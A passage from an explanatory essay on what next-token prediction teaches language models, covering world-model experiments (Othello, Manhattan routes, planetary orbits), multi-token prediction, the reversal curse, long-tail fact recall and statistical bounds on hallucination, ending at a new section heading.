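Log losses also let us compare models. If two models assign probabilities to the same text, the one with the lower total loss predicted it better, however the models work internally. Joint-embedding losses don't allow this comparison because each model produces its own targets. Halving every number in the embeddings cuts the squared error to a quarter without improving any prediction, and a collapsed model has zero error. Balestriero and LeCun acknowledge that the losses of recent JEPA models correlate poorly with performance on later tasks and may not fall steadily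 during training.

LeJEPA partly fixes this by holding the scale of the embeddings constant. Its training loss had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with image classification accuracy, and nearly 0.99 after a rescaling that depends on λ, so the loss is useful for choosing between versions of a LeJEPA model without labels. However, its loss isn't comparable with that of a different kind of model, and the evidence that a lower loss is better comes from particular classification tasks.

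## Whether models learn structure that does not change the next token

Next-token prediction can't collapse because its target is fixed, but its loss depends only on the tokens the network predicts. At any one point in a text, most facts about the situation it describes make no difference to the next token. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) calls such a fact an NTP-useless feature, one that an optimal predictor of the immediate next token doesn't need to compute. The fact may still matter ten or a thousand tokens later, but a transformer can reread the earlier text then, so it doesn't have to carry a full belief state forward. Only experiments can show how much of this structure it learns.

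### Othello boards with the same legal moves

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. The record of a game lists only the squares the players chose. A network trained to predict the next move from these records is not given the board, but it can't determine which moves are legal without computing something about the position.

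In 2023, Kenneth Li, Neel Nanda and their respective colleagues reported that they could read the state of the board from the activations of networks trained to predict Othello moves. Vafa and colleagues later found less complete boards when they pretrained a network on a million Othello games and then trained it further to output the full board. The network often got squares wrong, but its mistaken board frequently allowed the same legal moves as the true one, so it had recovered enough of the board to work out the next move.

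They also tested this on new tasks by assigning 0 or 1 to boards at random, training each network further on 100 examples, and checking its answers on other move lists. They repeated this 100 times. One score measured whether two move lists that lead to the same board got the same answer, and another measured whether different boards got different answers. Both run from 0 (uninformative) to 1 (perfect). For a transformer, next-token pretraining did not change the first score, 0.70, and lowered the second from 0.84 to 0.62. In all five kinds of network they tested, two different boards were more likely to get the same answer if they had the same legal moves.

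### Three routes by which training shapes a feature

These results don't explain why networks represent some squares worse than others, or why they represent the irrelevant ones at all. Rofin and colleagues trace both to the training signal. There are three ways training can change what a transformer's vector at a given position and layer contains.

In direct learning, the vector helps predict the next token, so an error on that token changes the vector. In pre-caching, later positions use the vector through attention, so errors on later tokens also change it. In circuit sharing, the vector changes without any error signal passing through it, because a transformer uses the same parameters at every position, and whatever it learns to compute at one position it tends to compute at others.

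To write this down, let L_j be the loss on the token after position j, and let L_j* be the same loss calculated with the chosen vector (at position i) held constant, so that no correction can pass through it. The gradient ∇, which tells the optimizer how to change the parameters, then splits into

direct = ∇L_i − ∇L_i*

pre-cached = Σ (∇L_j − ∇L_j*), summed over every j other than i

shared = Σ ∇L_j*, summed over every j

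When the three are added, the starred terms cancel and leave the whole training signal. There is therefore no fourth route.

Rofin and colleagues first blocked the indirect routes in two artificial tasks. In both, the network reads ten random tokens and then has to produce an answer. The answer is the most frequent token in the first task, and the token that most often came right after the token A in the second. While the network reads the ten tokens, neither the running count nor knowing that the previous token was A helps it predict the next one, because the tokens are random. To block pre-caching, they stopped errors at later positions from affecting earlier vectors, a method called myopic training. To block circuit sharing, they used one set of parameters for the random part and another for the rest.

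The networks represented the useless facts most weakly when both routes were blocked, and restoring either route improved the representation. Networks without pre-caching never learned the second task, which needs one layer to mark the tokens that follow an A and another to collect the marked tokens. Without pre-caching, nothing trains the first layer to make the marks.

For Othello, they trained a six-layer transformer on random games. They called a disc useful if changing its colour would change the set of legal moves, and useless otherwise. Linear functions read useful discs from the activations more accurately than useless ones at every layer, and the gap grew with depth. They then repeated the training run exactly and measured, at each step, how far each route moved the network's reading of a square towards its final value. These are the 95% intervals for the totals, where a positive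 number means that the route helped to build the representation:

| Route | Squares that affect the legal moves | Squares that don't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| All three | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

The direct route clearly helps only with the useful squares. The other two routes still build a weaker representation of the useless squares, mostly through circuit sharing. A square that is useless in one position matters in others, and the parameters that track it there also track it where it is useless. Rofin and colleagues computed the intervals for 16 central squares at every fourth move. They trained only one network, so the figures don't show how much the result would vary between training runs.

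Othello is a favourable case for the indirect routes, because nearly every square affects the legal moves in some game. Training would give no signal about a fact that never affects any token.

Experiments with small language models gave similar results. When Rofin and colleagues trained tiny models on simple children's stories, myopic training raised the average loss from 2.53 to 3.29, so pre-caching matters for predicting text. But the myopic models represented parts of speech and grammatical relations about as well as the non-myopic ones. A token's position in the story was the feature that did depend on pre-caching.

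The open model Gemma 2 is too expensive to retrain, so the researchers removed one feature at a time and compared the effect on the next token with the effect on later ones. Features that affected mostly the next token or mostly later tokens were more often about code or the formal structure of text. The features that mattered most for later tokens were not the ones that best predicted those tokens in advance. The researchers take this as evidence that a model's ability to predict a few tokens ahead comes mostly from features it needs for the next token anyway, rather than from planning.

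### Street maps and near-perfect prediction

A model can predict legal moves almost all the time without having learned any of the game's structure. Vafa, Chen and colleagues, in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, show this with a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. On a board with 1,000 rows, a program that gives each column a probability of 1/7, whatever the position, predicts a legal move more than 99% of the time. They also prove that a model recovers the rules in full if, in every position, it gives positive probability to every legal next token and to no others.

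Their main experiment used taxi journeys in Manhattan, which they mapped as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training text named a start and a destination, then listed directions such as north or south-west. They trained one network on shortest routes, another on shortest routes on a map with randomly altered distances, and a third on random walks. All three predicted a legal turn almost every time, and a linear function could identify the current intersection from their activations in over 90% of cases.

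Vafa and colleagues then used two stricter measures. Compression measures whether the network allows the same continuations after two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination. Distinction measures whether the network correctly allows different continuations when the intersection or the destination differs. They also forced the networks to take random legal detours, with a fixed probability at each turn.

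| Training routes | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 1% detours | Valid routes, 10% detours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% |
| Shortest, altered distances | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 3% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% |

The shortest-route texts average about 40 tokens, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, roughly a third of journeys include one. The share of valid routes fell by about the same amount, which suggests that the network rarely recovered from a detour. The researchers also reconstructed a map from the directions produced by the random-walk network, the best of the three. The map contained streets that pointed the wrong way and would have had to pass over other streets.

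All three networks had the same training objective, so the data must explain much of the difference between them. The random-walk network also had 39 times as many training tokens and 17 times as many parameters as the shortest-route network. But the network trained on altered distances was as large as the random-walk network, had 1.7 billion training tokens, and scored no better than the shortest-route network.

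The likelier explanation is that shortest routes leave most of the map unused. A legal turn that leads away from the destination never appears in those texts, so a perfect predictor of them would give it a probability of zero. The low distinction score may therefore partly reflect accurate prediction of a narrow corpus. This doesn't explain the poor compression score, because the shortest way onward from an intersection doesn't depend on how the driver got there. But the compression measure is strict, since a pair of routes fails if the network allows even one continuation after one route but not the other.

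Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in Othello. A network trained on championship games did badly on both measures and failed as soon as the researchers forced an unexpected move, while one trained on artificial games did well on both and kept playing legal moves. The result for artificial games seems to conflict with the 2025 finding that networks merge boards with the same legal moves. However, the earlier test examined a network's predictions about the game it was trained on, while the later one examined what a network learned from a few examples of a new task.

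They also gave eight language models from 2023 and 2024 puzzles about who sits in which of three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single answer. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it usually accepted different further clues after each, giving it a compression score of 0.21. The largest Qwen 1.5 model scored highest, at 0.53, although the paper's text says that no model exceeded 0.40. These chatbots had further training after pretraining, so the result is weak evidence about next-token prediction itself.

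### Planetary orbits and Newton's force

In the planetary experiment described earlier, Vafa and colleagues pretrained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the next position with an R² above 0.9999 but, after further training, gave nonsensical answers for the force on each planet. They searched for the formula that best fitted these forces in five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, three of which didn't include the distance between the planet and its sun. A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

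The force on a planet depends on the planet's own mass, but its path does not, because a heavier planet feels a stronger pull and is proportionally harder to move. Predicting the planet's next position therefore cannot teach a network its mass. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by including two force values from each test system in the further training, which is enough to determine the scale of the force. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, where both masses affect the paths, and the result was nearly the same.

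The follow-up, *From Kepler to Newton*, first attributes the failure to the setup. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made each bin a token. A transformer begins with a random vector for every token, so it has to learn from the data that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501. In the published network, the best linear map from these vectors to the true coordinates had an R² of only about 0.86. Under that map, a circular orbit becomes four blurred clumps. The network can't compute a planet's distance from the sun, or the force, without locating the planet precisely.

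Experiments on simple waves showed what a good map requires. With V bins and D training tokens, small networks followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · V^1.33 / D^1.15

so doubling the number of bins takes about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. With 7,000 bins, the improvement slowed as the data approached 100 million tokens, whereas cutting the number of bins to 128 helped a great deal.

*From Kepler to Newton* then dropped the tokens and trained networks to predict the coordinates under squared error. At first, small errors built up until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. Adding noise to the earlier positions during training fixed this, and the networks then predicted orbits better than the best token-based ones at every amount of data.

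Even so, Newton's force did not appear until the researchers changed one more thing, the length of the context. A network that could see only the last two positions represented the force almost perfectly (R² ≈ 0.999). One that could see 100 positions represented it less well (about 0.9), but it represented the shape and orientation of the elliptical orbit almost perfectly (0.998). Two positions r_{n−1} and r_n, a short time Δt apart, are enough to compute the next one by

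r_{n+1} ≈ 2r_n − r_{n−1} + a · Δt²

where a is the acceleration. The first two terms continue the path in a straight line. The last term is the correction for gravity, so a network with this short context has to compute something proportional to the force. With 100 positions, it can fit an ellipse to the points and extend it, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler did before Newton.

### Whether the objective or the setup was at fault

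The choice of tokens was a flaw in the setup, and a different choice largely fixes it. The missing force is harder to blame on the setup, because the network with the longer context also predicted better. An ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise than a force calculated from two. Training only for accurate prediction therefore does not favor Newton's solution here, and the researchers got that solution by withholding information that would have improved the predictions.

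The reply also doesn't show that its networks would pass the original test. Its experiments used a single planet and fixed the strength of the sun's pull, so no masses varied and the force depended only on position. They tested whether the force could be found in the activations, whereas Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network could use the force on a new task. The Newtonian network also predicted coordinates under squared error, which isn't next-token prediction in the usual sense.

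An ellipse is also a real description of the world, and it was enough for prediction because the simulations left out the pull between planets. If they had included planets heavy enough to disturb one another, computing forces would have been more useful for prediction. The objective and the setup therefore both contributed to the result. The objective rewards only what helps prediction, while the data, tokens and context determine what helps and which solution is easiest to reach.

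### Shortcuts through the text

In the street and orbit experiments, the missing structure wasn't needed for good predictions on the training data. Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan argue in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (2024) that in other cases the structure is needed, but only for a few tokens, and the surrounding text makes it hard to learn. During training, the network always sees the correct earlier tokens, and it can use them to predict the next token without learning the reasoning that would have produced them.

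For example, a text might list the doors of a building in which eight corridors lead out of a central hall, each passing through ten rooms without branching. The text then names the last room of one corridor and gives the route to it from the hall. The network can predict the first room on the route only by tracing the corridor back from the goal. Every later room is easy to predict, because only one door leads onward. If the network guesses evenly among the eight corridors, its loss is three bits on the first room and zero on the other nine.

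Guessing the first room leaves some loss, so a perfect predictor would learn to trace the corridor. But tracing takes about ten steps, and a network that has learned three of them predicts the first room no better than one that has learned none. The nine easy tokens don't help either, since the network can predict each from the room before it. If the text gave the route backwards from the goal, every token would need only one step. The order of the text can therefore decide whether a network learns to plan. Rofin and colleagues mention two remedies from other researchers, reordering the tokens and training the network to predict several at once.

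### Predicting several tokens at once

In multi-token prediction, a network predicts the next K tokens at each position and is trained on the sum of the K losses. Extra layers predict the more distant tokens, and developers can discard these layers after training and generate text one token at a time as usual. In the corridor example, the network would have to predict several rooms of the route before seeing the first one, so it couldn't use the shortcut.

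Zhong, Liao and colleagues tested this on the Manhattan routes, using the shortest-route data, in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026). They also tried latent semantic enhancement, which trains the network's prediction of its own later internal vector to be closer to both the vector it computes at that point and the vector for the correct token.

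| Measure | One token | Eight tokens | Eight tokens, enhanced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Current intersection read from activations | 0.926 | 0.964 | 0.967 |
| Compression | 0.108 | 0.114 | 0.143 |
| Distinction (precision) | 0.357 | 0.293 | 0.285 |
| Valid routes with 1% detours | 0.692 | 0.716 | 0.733 |

Predicting eight tokens made the driver's location easier to read from the network but made the network worse at telling different situations apart. Multi-token prediction alone gave a small gain on detours, which could be chance given an uncertainty of about 0.015 on each figure. With eight tokens, the enhancement scored slightly lower on distinction than plain multi-token prediction and well below the ordinary network, although Zhong and colleagues write that it preserves or improves distinction. Training on random walks instead of shortest routes helped far more in the 2024 experiment,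 which reached 0.50 on compression and 0.99 on distinction precision, although with a larger network and more text.

They attribute the loss of distinction to multi-token prediction, which pulls together any two histories that lead to the same later token. They show this in a tiny linear network with two paths, A to C to E and B to D to E. After ordinary training, the network predicts only C after A. After training to predict two tokens ahead, it also gives some weight to D after A because D leads to E too, even though the step from A to D never occurs in the data.

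When networks trained on artificial graphs learned to predict four tokens instead of one, the average probability of such an illegal shortcut rose from about 0.003% to 0.010%, and the total probability on illegal steps rose from about 0.5% to 1.5%. Multi-token prediction sometimes merges histories that should stay separate, whereas ordinary next-token prediction sometimes fails to merge ones that belong together.

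### The reversal curse and facts that other facts imply

A text can also determine a fact without stating it. In 2024, Lukas Berglund and colleagues reported that language models trained on statements of the form "A is B" often fail to learn that B is A, and called this the reversal curse. Detkov and Thomson give the example of a model that trains on "Tom's parent is Mary" and doesn't learn that Mary's child is Tom.

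The log loss doesn't penalise this failure. Training on the sentence raises the probability of "Mary" after "Tom's parent is". But if "Mary's child is" never occurs in the corpus, no term in the total loss depends on the probability of "Tom" after it. A network can therefore reach the minimum loss on the corpus whether or not it learns the reverse, and how it generalises determines which happens.

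Detkov and Thomson studied this in artificial worlds with 1,024 numbered states and a few actions that lead from one state to another. In one world, "right" always undoes "left", so if left leads from state 2 to state 1, right leads from 1 to 2. They trained networks on paths made of 95% of the possible moves and tested them on the remaining 5%, all of which could be deduced from the moves in training.

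When the networks saw each intermediate state on a path, they learned every move in the training data but got fewer than 1% of the other moves right. Larger networks, larger worlds and longer training didn't help. The networks' errors were systematic, and across several such worlds, 64% of the wrong answers were the state that a different action would have led to from the same state, as though left and right did the same thing.

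Detkov and Thomson then hid the intermediate states, so that a network received only the starting state and the actions and had to predict where they led. On the same paths, the networks now predicted an average of 96% of the unseen moves correctly in worlds where one action undoes another, where the order of two actions doesn't matter, or where two actions together equal a third. A network can memorize each move separately when the intermediate states are visible, but when they are hidden it has to infer the state after the first action before it can apply the second.

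They describe this as a change of objective, but only what the network sees first is different. The penalty for a wrong answer is the same in both cases, as it was when they trained language models on two wordings of the same family relations.

Hiding the intermediate states also has limits. Neither method taught networks that repeating an action three, four or five times leads back to the start. Networks trained on two-step paths correctly predicted 95% of the moves that followed directly from the training data, but only 49% of those that required inferring another unseen move first, and 15% of those that required one more inference. Training on four-step paths raised the second figure from 49% to 95%.

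The reverse of a relation is especially hard to learn when it has several right answers. Detkov and Thomson built artificial family trees and varied the chance that a parent had a second child. When every parent had one child, the networks trained on hidden states correctly inferred 99% of the unseen relations between parents and children. This fell to 63% when the chance of a second child was 10%, and to 3% or less when it was 75% or more. Parents in their Wikidata families had 2.5 children on average, which probably explains why neither wording taught the language models to infer a child from a parent.

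## Whether rare facts and skills are learned as models grow

The family relations that Detkov and Thomson's networks failed to infer never appeared in the training text. Many other facts appear only once or a few times. Researchers call such rare facts and skills the long tail. If networks learn roughly in order of frequency, an assumption of the quantization model, larger ones should learn more of the long tail.

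### Accuracy and the number of documents

Research on this question largely starts with *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022). For each trivia question, the researchers counted the pretraining documents that mention both its subject and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for the question of where Dante was born. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when around ten documents matched and over 55% when around 10,000 did. The counts are rough, because many matched documents don't contain the fact. When the researchers checked one matched document for each of 300 questions, only a third of the documents contained enough to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant.

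Rare questions don't seem to be harder in themselves, since people who could read the relevant background text did best on them. For a more direct test, Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on a web corpus, then deleted every document relevant to a sample of questions, about 30% of the corpus, and trained the model again from scratch. The second model did much worse on questions that originally had many relevant documents. Both models did poorly on questions that originally had few, so the first model had learned little from those documents.

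Accuracy on rare questions improved slowly as models grew. In the BLOOM family, accuracy on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of parameters (R² = 0.98). By extending this line, Kandpal and colleagues estimated that matching the accuracy of people or of a strong specialised system would take more than 10¹⁸ parameters, about six million times the size of the largest BLOOM model. (The paper's introduction gives 10¹⁵.) Both figures are far beyond the sizes they measured, so they are better evidence of how slowly those models improved than of how large later models would need to be.

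### Recall in the models of 2025 and 2026

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 newer models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. The models included GPT-4.1, GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5, Gemini 3 and the open Gemma 3 family. The study distinguished whether a model had stored a fact from whether it could recall it, which an ordinary quiz does not do.

To test storage, they gave the model the Wikipedia passage up to the point where the missing name or date appears, typically about 100 words, and had it complete the sentence or answer a question about it. To test recall, they asked four short questions without the passage, two in each direction, such as where the band Oasis played their first gig and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A fact counted as recalled only if the model usually answered all four correctly.

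GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts, but failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them when they had to answer immediately. When the models could "think", which means generating intermediate text before the answer, they failed on 11–12%. For Gemini 3 Pro, Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-visited and most-visited Wikipedia pages:

| Gemini 3 Pro | Least-visited fifth of pages | Most-visited fifth |
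| --- | --- | --- |
| Facts stored | 94.5% | 99.5% |
| Stored facts recalled without thinking | 63.3% | 84.6% |
| Stored facts recalled with thinking | 83.4% | 95.9% |

The popularity of these facts has little effect on whether this model has stored them, but a large effect on how easily it can retrieve them. The 2022 extrapolation now looks too pessimistic. Without thinking before it answers, Gemini 3 Pro recalls about 60% of the facts from the least-visited pages, on a test that requires four correct answers. Google doesn't publish the model's size, but it must be far smaller than 10¹⁸ parameters, which would fill a million terabytes at one byte each.

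The two studies don't measure rarity in the same way, though. A Wikipedia page with few visitors may contain facts that appear in hundreds of other documents, whereas Kandpal and colleagues' rare questions had fewer than 100 relevant documents of any kind. Developers also tend to favour Wikipedia when they assemble a corpus, so models may learn other kinds of knowledge less well. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites studies in which models did well on standard bar exam questions but often invented answers about local statutes, the procedures of lower courts and rarely cited cases.

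The 95–98% from the storage test could be somewhat too high. Calderon and colleagues excluded facts that seemed guessable, but the test's hundred words of context may still help a model work out an answer that it hasn't stored.

### The same fact in two directions

A network that stored facts independently of their wording would recognise a marriage equally well whichever spouse the sentence named first. He, He and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* with OLMo 2, whose training data is public. They searched Dolma, an 11-terabyte corpus, for names of people and places taken from a large database. About two-thirds of the names appeared fewer than 1,000 times, and about 5% appeared more than 100,000 times.

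They then picked pairs in which one name was very common and the other very rare, joined by a relation that holds equally in both directions. The model had to say whether the statement was true. OLMo 2 13B, for example, agreed that the footballer Diego Maradona has a sibling named Raul Maradona, but not that Raul Maradona has a sibling named Diego Maradona. These are the results for the larger OLMo 2 32B, when one name appeared at least 100,000 times and the other at most 1,000 times:

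| Relation | Recognised with the common name first | Recognised with the rare name first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Married to | 70.9% | 45.0% |
| Has a sibling named | 78.6% | 67.5% |
| Is twinned with (towns) | 17.6% | 11.0% |
| Borders | 14.7% | 14.1% |

The first three differences were statistically significant. When both names were common, the order made no significant difference for any relation. The difference for siblings shrank from 11 percentage points to less than one as the rarer name became more common. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B showed a similar pattern, although it is not publicly known how much of their training data overlaps with Dolma.

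He and colleagues suggest that writers usually put the better-known person first, so the training text mostly gives the fact in that order. They didn't test this explanation. Their test used only true statements and counted a fact as recognised if the model answered "yes" with any of up to 36 versions of the names. A model that is simply more likely to answer "yes" when a sentence opens with a famous name would get the same scores. Including statements that are false in both directions would help separate the two explanations.

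Calderon and colleagues found a related difference in GPT-5, which recalled 82.9% of facts when the question followed the order of the Wikipedia text and 74% when it reversed that order. In multiple-choice questions, the reversed order was no harder for the models. The researchers conclude that the reversal curse is a failure of recall, and that the models know the relation in both directions. That conclusion seems too strong, because a model can answer a reversed multiple-choice question using the direction it learned. If the question asks which band played its first show at a given venue and lists Oasis as an option, the model can start from Oasis and check where the band first played.

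### Frequency and the form of what a network learns

Frequency also affects how a network represents a fact. Researchers have found that a single linear function can sometimes approximate much of a network's computation of a relation, such as which instrument a musician plays. For example, the function might take the vector for "Miles Davis" from a middle layer and output something close to the final vector from which the network predicts "trumpet". The same function also works for Cat Stevens and "guitar".

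Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, looked for such functions for 25 relations, including countries' capitals and companies' chief executives. They scored each function by how often an edit made with it worked, for example by changing a musician's vector so that the model named a different musician's instrument. This score had a correlation of 0.82 with how often, on average, the two members of a pair, such as a country and its capital, appeared near each other in the training text, and a weaker correlation (0.66) with how often the first member appeared on its own.

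A nearly perfect linear function usually appeared once the pairs in a relation had occurred together about 1,000 times on average in OLMo 7B, 2,000 in GPT-J and 4,000 in OLMo 1B. In the OLMo models, this held whether the network reached that number early or late in training. The study is correlational, and three models are too few to show that larger ones need fewer examples. Still, Li and colleagues define a world model in terms of simple functions of the activations, so by their definition a network may have a world model of capital cities but not of the stars in a constellation, even if it answers some questions about both.

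*Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies a skill instead of single facts. The model has to compare two entities, for example by picking whether France or Brazil is larger. France appears 211.5 million times in the OLMo 2 corpus and Brazil 67.3 million times, so a model that picks the country that appears more often gets this question wrong. But larger countries tend to appear more often (a correlation of 0.62 on logarithmic scales), so this shortcut works better than chance.

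At many points in training, Chan and colleagues checked whether a model's choices were best predicted by how often each name had appeared so far, which name came first in the question, or the true values. Models first favoured the more frequent name, then the name in a particular position, and only later, if at all, the correct answer. In OLMo 2 32B, frequency was the best predictor at the earliest public checkpoint for 15 of 18 tasks. These included eight of the nine tasks that asked for the smaller value, where the more frequent name is usually wrong, so the early choices didn't just reflect partial knowledge.

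To find out what leads a model to stop relying on shortcuts, researchers trained networks of 163 million parameters on 1.1 billion tokens of ordinary text mixed with sentences that stated correct comparisons. When these sentences made up 0.01% of the data or less, the networks never learned to compare and kept choosing by position. At 0.1%, they learned to compare correctly after about 2,500 training steps, and at 1%, within 1,000. When the researchers selected text that mentioned every country about equally often, the networks favored familiar names less and learned to compare sooner. Selecting text this way also changes its subject matter, which may explain part of the improvement.

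The OLMo 2 models had no such extra sentences. When asked about countries' areas, the versions with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters kept choosing by position throughout training. The 13-billion model learned the task after about a trillion tokens, and the 32-billion model after about 400 billion. A network can therefore fail to learn a rare skill either because its data contain too few examples or because it is too small to learn from the examples it has.

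### Facts seen only once

Some failures would remain even in a very large network. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that the share of facts that occur only once in the training data puts a lower bound on the error rate of a base model (one that has had only pretraining). The argument first appeared in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). It applies to arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that can't be worked out from other facts.

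Suppose a corpus contains ten sentences that state a birthday. Five are about Einstein, three are about Marie Curie, and the other two are each about a different obscure person. If someone hides one of the ten at random, there is a 2 in 10 chance that the other nine don't mention that person. So a reasonable estimate is that the next birthday sentence from the same source has a 20% chance of being about someone new. This estimate goes back to Alan Turing.

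A base model that imitates the source well will also write about new people in about 20% of its birthday sentences. It has no evidence about their birthdays, so it will get about 364 in 365 of those dates wrong, and about 19.9% of its birthday sentences will be false. The 20% estimate comes from the share of sentences about people mentioned once (two in ten), not the share of people mentioned once (two in four).

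With so few sentences the estimate is very uncertain, and Kalai and colleagues' theorem allows for this. For birthdays and N training examples, the error rate is, with 99% probability, at least

share seen once − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

If the share is 20% and δ is zero, the floor is about 18% for 100 million examples but under 8% for a million. δ measures miscalibration, as the difference between the total probability the model gives to the answers it rates above a certain cut-off and the share of the training distribution those answers make up.

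The log loss tends to make δ small. If the model gave those answers too much probability in total, scaling them all down by the same factor would lower its loss, and Kalai and colleagues show that δ is the slope of the loss under this scaling. So a network that has stopped improving in this way must have a δ near zero. A model at the exact optimum would make no errors if the source contained none, but with realistic amounts of data, the calibration that the log loss encourages makes some false statements unavoidable.

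In simulations, *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) found that the rate of false statements rose roughly in proportion to the share of facts that appeared once in the training data. Giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the corpus, halved the rate in some cases but increased the KL divergence, meaning the model predicted the data less accurately.

The floor doesn't apply to facts that follow from a rule. A model can tell that 2.345754 is less than 8.754 without having seen the comparison. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) argue that many scientific results lie between arbitrary facts and facts that follow from a rule, because existing data make some unseen candidates more plausible than others. A model whose proposals each have a 50% chance of being true makes, on average,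 one discovery for every false proposal. At 10%, it makes one for every nine. The researchers trained models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences, and varied how many training facts appeared only once. Models trained on more of these facts recovered more results that postdated their training data. So a model trained on many one-off facts also learns to propose new things, some of which are true.

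### Deterministic tasks with improbable answers

Rarity matters even when a task has one correct answer that anyone could compute from the question. McCoy, Yao and colleagues argued this in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023). One of their tasks was to decode a message in which each letter is replaced with the one 13 places further on in the alphabet, so that "hello" becomes "uryyb". The rule is the same for every message, but GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sequence of words and only 13% when it was an unlikely one.

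A predictor that isn't sure of its decoding would lean towards common words. By Bayes' rule, the odds between two possible answers are the odds from the coded letters multiplied by the odds from ordinary language. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the network's imperfect decoding favours the correct word over a similar one by 20 to 1. If the two words are equally common in that position, the correct one has a 95% probability. If the wrong word is 100 times as common, the correct one has a 17% probability. Favouring common words is sensible when predicting ordinary text, where they are usually right, but it works poorly for decoding a list of passwords, where the common word is no more likely to be correct.

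In 2024, the same researchers repeated the tests on o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before answering. It did much better overall, especially on unusual versions of common tasks, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word. But its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. It also used fewer reasoning tokens when the answer was probable.

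Kalai and colleagues describe a simpler case where reasoning helped. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 how many times the letter D occurs in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The tokenizer splits the word into pieces such as "EEP", so the network doesn't receive individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled out the word and correctly counted one. Writing out the steps makes the answer depend less on what usually follows such a question. For recall of facts, thinking nearly halved the difference between rare and popular facts in Gemini 3 Pro but didn't remove it, which is similar to the results for o1.

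### What scale, search and further training repair

A network may fail in these ways because it has too few examples to learn from, too little capacity to learn from the examples it has, or no reliable way to recall what it has stored.

Making a model larger mostly fixes failures caused by a lack of capacity. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of Wikipedia facts that the model had not stored and could not work out by thinking fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. The OLMo 2 comparisons also needed a larger model. Kandpal and colleagues thought that training repeatedly on the same documents might also help a network memorise rare facts, but they didn't test it.

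Collecting more text helps only a little with facts that the corpus lacks or rarely states. Kandpal and colleagues compared five corpora that different groups had collected and found that questions well covered in one tended to be well covered in the others (rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97). They also estimated that a corpus five times as large would usually raise accuracy only slightly. More text from the web mostly repeats what is already common, so developers would have to look for the rare material deliberately.

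Search tools can supply a missing fact if some document records it. Kandpal and colleagues tested open models from 2021 and 2022 with up to 20 billion parameters. When they gave the models the Wikipedia paragraph containing the answer, accuracy rose most on questions about rare facts, and the models then did better on those than on questions about common facts. A keyword search that returned three paragraphs also helped most with rare facts, though it found the right paragraph slightly less often for rare subjects. Search doesn't necessarily give a model a skill it lacks. For example, a model that has looked up the areas of France and Brazil must still compare the two numbers.

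Further training can't supply a birthday that nobody wrote down, but it can teach a model to answer "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that developers' tests discourage this answer. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give it no credit, so a model scores higher by guessing. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a stated threshold, and setting the penalty for wrong answers to match. With a 90% threshold, a correct answer would earn one point, a wrong answer would lose nine, and abstaining would earn zero. A model with 80% confidence would then have an expected score of minus one for answering, so it should abstain.

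As models grow, their storage of facts improves more than their recall. Among the Gemma models, the share of facts that were stored but not recalled without thinking rose with size to as much as 40%. In models trained to reason, thinking recovered 40–65% of such facts, compared with 5–20% of the facts they hadn't stored. This suggests that thinking mainly helps a model recall facts it has already stored.

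Other remedies for poor recall are less certain. Calderon and colleagues suggest adding questions and answers to the pretraining data, or training the model afterwards to use its stored knowledge better, but they tested neither. Badhe and colleagues point out that common methods of generating text discard the least probable tokens, which can include the correct rare name, so some recall failures may occur after the network has computed its probabilities. Thinking also takes time and computation. In the strongest models, 10–20% of the Wikipedia facts were accessible only through thinking, so a model that answers immediately will miss them.

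## What text written for human purposes leaves out

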